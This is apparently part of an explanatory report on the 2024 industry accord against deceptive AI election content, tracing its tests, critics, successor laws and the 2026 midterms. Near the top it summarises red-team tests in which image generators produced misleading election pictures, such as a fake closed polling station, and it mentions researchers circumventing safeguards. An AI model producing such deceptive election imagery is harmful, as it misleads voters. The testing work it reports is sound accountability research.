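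The tools failed in 41% of the 160 tests. The results differed sharply between pictures of candidates and pictures of voting, as the table of failure rates shows. (The 30% for DreamStudio is calculated from its other two figures.)

| Image generator | Maker | Candidates | Voting | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | OpenAI | 0% | 55% | 28% |
| DreamStudio | Stability AI | 30% | 40% | 35% |
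| Image Creator | Microsoft | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| Midjourney | Midjourney (not a signatory) | 65% | 65% | 65% |

ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every picture of a candidate, the kind of fake the accord most clearly covers. Many of the voting pictures, such as ballots in a dumpster, would fall outside the accord's definition. Others would probably count, such as Image Creator's picture of a Florida polling station with a sign reading "CLOSED", which could easily mislead people about where they could vote.

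DreamStudio's score overstates how well its safeguards worked. It rarely refused a request, and it scored fairly well only because many of its pictures contained obvious errors. A better image model with the same safeguards would have failed more often.

These results are closer to a baseline than a test of compliance, because the group ran the tests in February 2024, the month the companies signed, according to GZERO Media's *AI election safeguards aren't great*. *Fake Image Factories II* (2024), a follow-up by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that Midjourney made misleading pictures of Biden and Trump in half of the tests, even though it had pledged to block them. Midjourney never signed the accord, so this shows a gap in membership more than a broken promise under the accord.

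The first report also gives a reason for caution about Community Notes, which X had cited to Warner. X had promised that a note on one image would appear automatically on matching ones. In August 2023, an AI-generated picture of Trump at a cookout spread on X. One post carried a correction, but two earlier posts of the picture did not, and copies without a correction drew up to 369,500 views. This is a single case from before the accord, so it can't show how well the feature worked during the 2024 campaign.

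Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a March 2024 test of chatbots. The accord's definition does not cover written answers, so the title refers to promises the companies had made separately. OpenAI had announced in January that ChatGPT would direct certain questions about voting procedure to CanIVote.org, and Anthropic had announced in February that Claude would suggest TurboVote.org. Proof News put six questions to the free versions of four chatbots. The reporters had already sent all six to the companies as examples of questions that produced wrong answers.

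In a small test of six questions per chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet never gave the promised links. Meta AI linked to a government website every time, and Google's Gemini referred users to Google Search, as their makers had promised. Anthropic blamed "a couple of bugs" for delaying its feature, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given an exact start date. OpenAI seems to have fixed the problem later, since it told the Brennan Center that about a million ChatGPT responses had directed users to CanIVote.org in the month before the election.

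Companies could also make outside testing difficult. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's usage policy in May 2024 barred researchers from deliberately getting around its safeguards without its support. The researchers who tested the image generators had done this. More than 350 people from the technology industry, universities and the media had signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect such independent research. David Vorhaus, who led Google's work on election integrity, told CyberScoop that the company welcomed "external scrutiny".

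## Was the accord toothless, and what has followed it?

A signatory that ignored the accord risked little more than bad publicity. The accord's defenders mostly accept this, but argue that nobody could have got a stricter agreement in February 2024 and that a weak one was better than none.

### The argument over a voluntary pledge

The Brennan Center called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" in early 2024, but its more practical complaint was that the signatories had set no benchmarks and didn't have to report, so outsiders would struggle to tell real work from "PR window-dressing". About half of the companies had made similar promises at the White House the summer before and had reported little on those either. The Brennan Center wanted monthly reports with figures, such as how many people worked full time on identifying AI content and how much of it each company removed. Such reports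 would still have missed some misuse, because Meta and Stability AI give away models that anyone can run on their own computers without the companies seeing how they are used.

*Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), a statement the US media advocacy group Free Press released on the day of the launch, dismissed the accord as more "empty promises". Between November 2022 and November 2023, by the group's count, Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped 17 policies that protected elections or limited abuse, and laid off more than 40,000 people, many of them in content moderation. The signatories did not promise to restore any of those policies or jobs.

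A year later, Just Security compared the accord's transparency commitment unfavorably with the Santa Clara Principles, an existing standard for social media companies. Under those principles, companies should report figures on how often they enforce their rules and how accurate their automated decisions are. The criticism is hard to answer because the accord's signatories could have copied that standard.

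The best defence of the accord came from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Its *Tech firms’ promise to fight election fakes is a good start* accepts that the criticisms were valid but calls them "beside the point". It argues that nobody had a complete solution to election fakes, and that even a perfect one would have come too late for the 2024 votes. Bruegel was right about the timing. The EU had already agreed its AI Act in outline, yet the Act's labelling duties did not apply until August 2026. But lack of time excuses only some of the failures. Bruegel also thought that companies without the staff to build new tools should at least share good practice and be open about what they did, and NetApp and Zefr never reported anything.

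The same accord also applied wherever the companies operated, including countries with no law on deepfakes. It is unclear how much voters in those countries gained, because most of the reporting and testing concerned the United States. Free Press pointed out that the signatories did not commit to hiring moderators who knew the local languages.

The accord's most tangible benefit was probably giving outsiders something to quote. Senator Mark Warner based his 2024 questions to companies on it, the Brennan Center turned it into a scorecard, and campaigners were still citing it in 2026. But four companies had not answered Warner when he published the replies, and they faced no obvious consequences.

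In his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), Sen. Mark Warner also describes voluntary efforts like the accord, together with state laws, as "some of the only meaningful interventions" before the midterms. He calls them imperfect and no substitute for federal legislation.

In principle, a regulator could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. The Federal Trade Commission has used the US ban on such practices against companies that misled their users. In 2014 Snapchat, whose owner later signed the accord, settled charges that it had misled people by saying their messages would disappear. The commission has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that the claim mattered to their decisions. The promise of "seeking to detect" deepfakes would be a poor basis for a case,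 since almost any effort counts as seeking. A specific claim, such as Microsoft's promise to remove false information about voting from LinkedIn, carries more legal risk. No regulator appears to have brought a case over the accord.

### Did the accord prevent a deepfake crisis in 2024?

In February 2025 the Brennan Center acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of AI-generated disinformation changing the outcome of a major election. Romania came closest to an exception. Its Constitutional Court cited the extensive use of AI when it annulled the presidential election, but the ruling concerned a whole online campaign rather than a single fake video.

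Research suggests explanations other than the accord for the quiet year. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined the cases that WIRED magazine had collected from elections around the world in 2024. Half of them, 39, were meant to deceive. For each of those, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. None of the estimates exceeded a few hundred dollars, according to the magazine Reason. One video in the collection showed a hired actor and used no AI.

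If cheap substitutes were available, blocking AI tools would have stopped only the least determined deceivers. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that studying why people want misinformation is more useful than studying how others supply it. The security expert Schneier agrees in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, arguing that people often share such content to signal which side they are on. But the WIRED collection contains only cases that someone noticed, so it would miss a fake good enough to escape attention.

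Meta likewise reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024. This share covers only what fact-checkers chose to examine and managed to identify, so it doesn't measure how much such content was on Facebook and Instagram.

Other falsehoods spread widely without AI. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* describes the two big false stories of the last weeks of the US campaign, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about federal hurricane relief, and reports Schneier's view that AI drove neither. It adds that the fake Biden robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it. A researcher PolitiFact interviewed said deepfakes still stirred up hostility between parties and reinforced misleading ideas about candidates.

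Another explanation is that many people who make political deepfakes don't want to fool anyone. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, found that only a fraction of the deepfakes in a database of incidents were deceptive. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote someone, because a hidden attack could damage their reputation or land them in court. Laws, fines and public disapproval may therefore have prevented some of the deception that a defender of the accord would say the signatories prevented.

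None of this shows that the accord had no effect, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without it. ChatGPT refused many requests for pictures of politicians before the US election, but it was already blocking every test picture of a candidate in February 2024, the month OpenAI signed. Meta's disclosure rule for political advertisers was also older than the accord. A good test would have been to run the same prompts on signatories' and non-signatories' tools just before the accord's launch and again in the autumn, but nobody seems to have published one. Even that would not have separated the accord's effect from that of other pressures on the companies in an election year.

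### Other pledges and binding law

The White House commitments of 2023 had similar weaknesses. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%.

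Companies scored highest on their commitment to mark AI content, averaging 92%. Some earned those points only because they made no audio or image models, but the seven that did make them still averaged 84%. Companies scored lowest on protecting their models from theft, with 17%.

Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft a high score, but the Brennan Center had rated it "not met" on assessing its models for election risks. The two projects covered different promises. They also used different evidence, as Wang and colleagues searched the companies' publications while the Brennan Center relied on what each company reported. A company's rating can therefore depend as much on how the evidence was gathered as on what the company did.

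The EU has turned some of the accord's promises into law. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must reduce risks to elections, and the Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so. The European Commission can fine platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for violations. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required makers of AI tools to put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate, which the accord's signatories had promised only to work toward. Systems already on sale get four extra months to comply.

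Many fakes still go unlabelled. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, collected posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, all of which belong to accord signatories. Among 400 posts found by searching for risky subjects such as war, floods and Trump, they identified 43 deepfakes. The platforms had labelled only 14 of these (33%). The true share labelled may be lower, because the researchers counted a post as fake only when they could see clear signs.

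They also made realistic pictures and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them in September 2026. Most of the files carried standard provenance signals, but the platforms labelled only 36 of 59 uploads (61%). Instagram labelled 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59% and X 41%. TikTok had said in 2024 that it read Content Credentials, which OpenAI's tools attach, but it labelled neither of the test files from OpenAI.

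The test was small, the AI Act's duties were only weeks old, and Rijsbosch and colleagues did not try to judge whether the platforms were breaking the law. Still, a binding rule doesn't make detection work, especially when someone has stripped the signals from a file. The main advantage of a binding rule over the accord is that a regulator can demand an explanation.

In the United States, 26 states had passed laws on AI in elections by the end of 2025, but courts have ruled against some of these laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with the federal statute protecting platforms from liability for users' posts. X, which signed the accord, was one of the plaintiffs. The judge struck down a second California law on free speech grounds, and the 2026 ruling on Montana's law was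 based on the same grounds. The accord avoids this problem because it is voluntary, which is a point in its favour.

It is also unclear whether the state laws change how campaigns behave. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) estimated how much AI content 12,977 candidates produced between 2023 and 2025. Overall, candidates covered by a state law used about as much as others. Among candidates for federal office, those covered by a law used slightly less, though the study can't show that the laws were the reason. Most of the laws apply only to seriously deceptive content, so a candidate could obey one and still use a lot of AI.

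### After the accord's term ended

The signatories do not appear to have renewed the accord after 2024. In June 2026, 24 organisations, including the NAACP and Common Cause, asked technology companies to "commit, or re-commit" to it for future elections, which they would probably not have done if a renewal were in force. In the same letter, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), they complained that several platforms had cut back their election programmes over the previous year and a half.

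Meta is the clearest case. On 7 January 2025, a week after the accord's term ended, it announced that it would replace its fact-checking partners in the United States with notes written by users, much like X's. In August 2026, 18 lawmakers wrote to ask how Meta would protect voters, according to *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026), from Rep. Kevin Mullin's office. Capitol Releases reports that they also criticised a new Meta tool that could make deepfakes of users without their consent. Meta had withdrawn the tool shortly after launch.

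*Meta Election Integrity Letter 8.17.26* (2026), from Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, includes among its examples the kind of fake the accord was written for. A video in the style of a news bulletin circulated days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025 and falsely showed the candidate Catherine Connolly, who went on to win, pulling out of the race.

Other signatories added safeguards. YouTube introduced a system for detecting AI content in May 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found a sharp rise in labels on videos uploaded that summer. X had no specific AI labels in January 2026, according to a British parliamentary briefing they cite, but was applying them automatically by August. They also found Google's SynthID watermark in files from OpenAI and from Runway, a video company that never signed the accord. The Brennan Center had hoped in 2024 that Google would share this technology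 with the other signatories. The new EU rules are at least as likely as the accord to have caused these changes.

### The 2026 midterms

Warner wrote to 17 companies on 16 March 2026, a week after the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released AI-generated videos of a senator and a Senate candidate. Eight of the companies had never signed the accord: Bluesky, Canva, Cohere, Midjourney, Pinterest, Reddit, Synthesia and xAI, which had taken over X in 2025. He asked them for much more than the signatories had promised.

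| Subject | The accord in 2024 | Warner's request in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI content | Work toward machine-readable marks | Attach them, along with prominent visible watermarks |
| Businesses that resell a tool | No commitment | Licence terms that require the same marks |
| Detection tools | Explore ways to share them | Share them with platforms, other toolmakers and trusted news organisations |
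| Victims of impersonation | A public reporting channel, as one option | A clear way to report fakes, and prompt contact from the company |
| Fakes that break a platform's rules | No commitment to publish them | A public database |

In May, Republican Rep. Mike Lawler and Democratic Rep. Josh Gottheimer wrote to OpenAI, Google, X and four other companies about political bias and misinformation in their chatbots' answers, an issue the accord had left out (Lawler's office, *Lawler, Gottheimer Press for Accountability From AI Companies Ahead of 2026 Elections*, 2026).

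By October, Warner and other senior Democrats thought the companies were backsliding on election security. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported their call for stronger safeguards against false voting information and deceptive AI content. Targeted News Service quotes them urging the companies to "enhance--not reduce" election security in the final days.

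Warner told reporters on 21 October that he had sent 25 companies a "fairly testy letter", probably the same one. "They have hugely failed at this," he said (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). He accused them of breaking a promise to take down or clearly label election fakes. The accord contains no such promise, although some companies' own policies do. Warner was also up for re-election 13 days later, so his verdict is better evidence of political frustration than of what the companies had done.

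Campaigns themselves used more AI. Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) reports that the use of AI in campaign advertisements had "exploded" by May. One "satirical" ad in Kentucky used AI-generated videos to accuse Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, of a three-way relationship with two Democratic congresswomen. House Democrats planned to push for a federal law in 2027 if they won control.

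Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an estimate of nearly $80 million spent on broadcasting AI advertisements in the 2026 election cycle. Much of this spending would have fallen outside the accord even if the companies had renewed it, because no television station signed it.

Gueorguieva and colleagues' own data stop at 2025, before most of the midterm campaign, but they show that detectable AI content rose between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures. Software flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images. The researchers checked 505 flagged images on X and found no disclosure by the candidate or by X on any of them.

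Many of the campaign pictures flagged as AI-generated could be real photographs, which need no AI disclosure. When the researchers tested their detector on 340 pictures, half of them AI-generated, it wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 real ones, or roughly one in ten. That rate is higher than the 6.1% of campaign pictures it flagged. The paper also counts all AI content, most of which may be harmless, so it does not show how many deceptive fakes voters saw in 2026. No such count seems to have appeared yet.

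### Proposals for a stronger accord

In its February 2025 assessment, the Brennan Center proposed that any future accord spell out what companies must report and how outsiders can check it. Signatories would pay into a common fund for independent audits, and a board of experts from universities and civil society would supervise the auditors. Pooling the money matters because an auditor hired by one company has a reason to please it. The Brennan Center also wanted civil society groups to help write any future accord and to evaluate the companies regularly. Their only role in the 2024 accord was in consultations that companies chose to hold.

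An auditor would still need access to the companies' data, and a voluntary accord can't force them to provide it. Just Security proposed that companies open more of their data to independent researchers, but several had been restricting access. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow what was spreading on its platforms, and X raised the price of its data beyond what many could pay.

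Verified Voting and the other organisations behind the June 2026 letter made the most specific request for published data. They asked each company to publish reports before and after the November elections on how many problems it had found and what it had done about them, broken down by detection method, rule broken and language. With such figures for 2024, the Brennan Center could have checked how often X enforced the rules on misleading media that earned it a "met".
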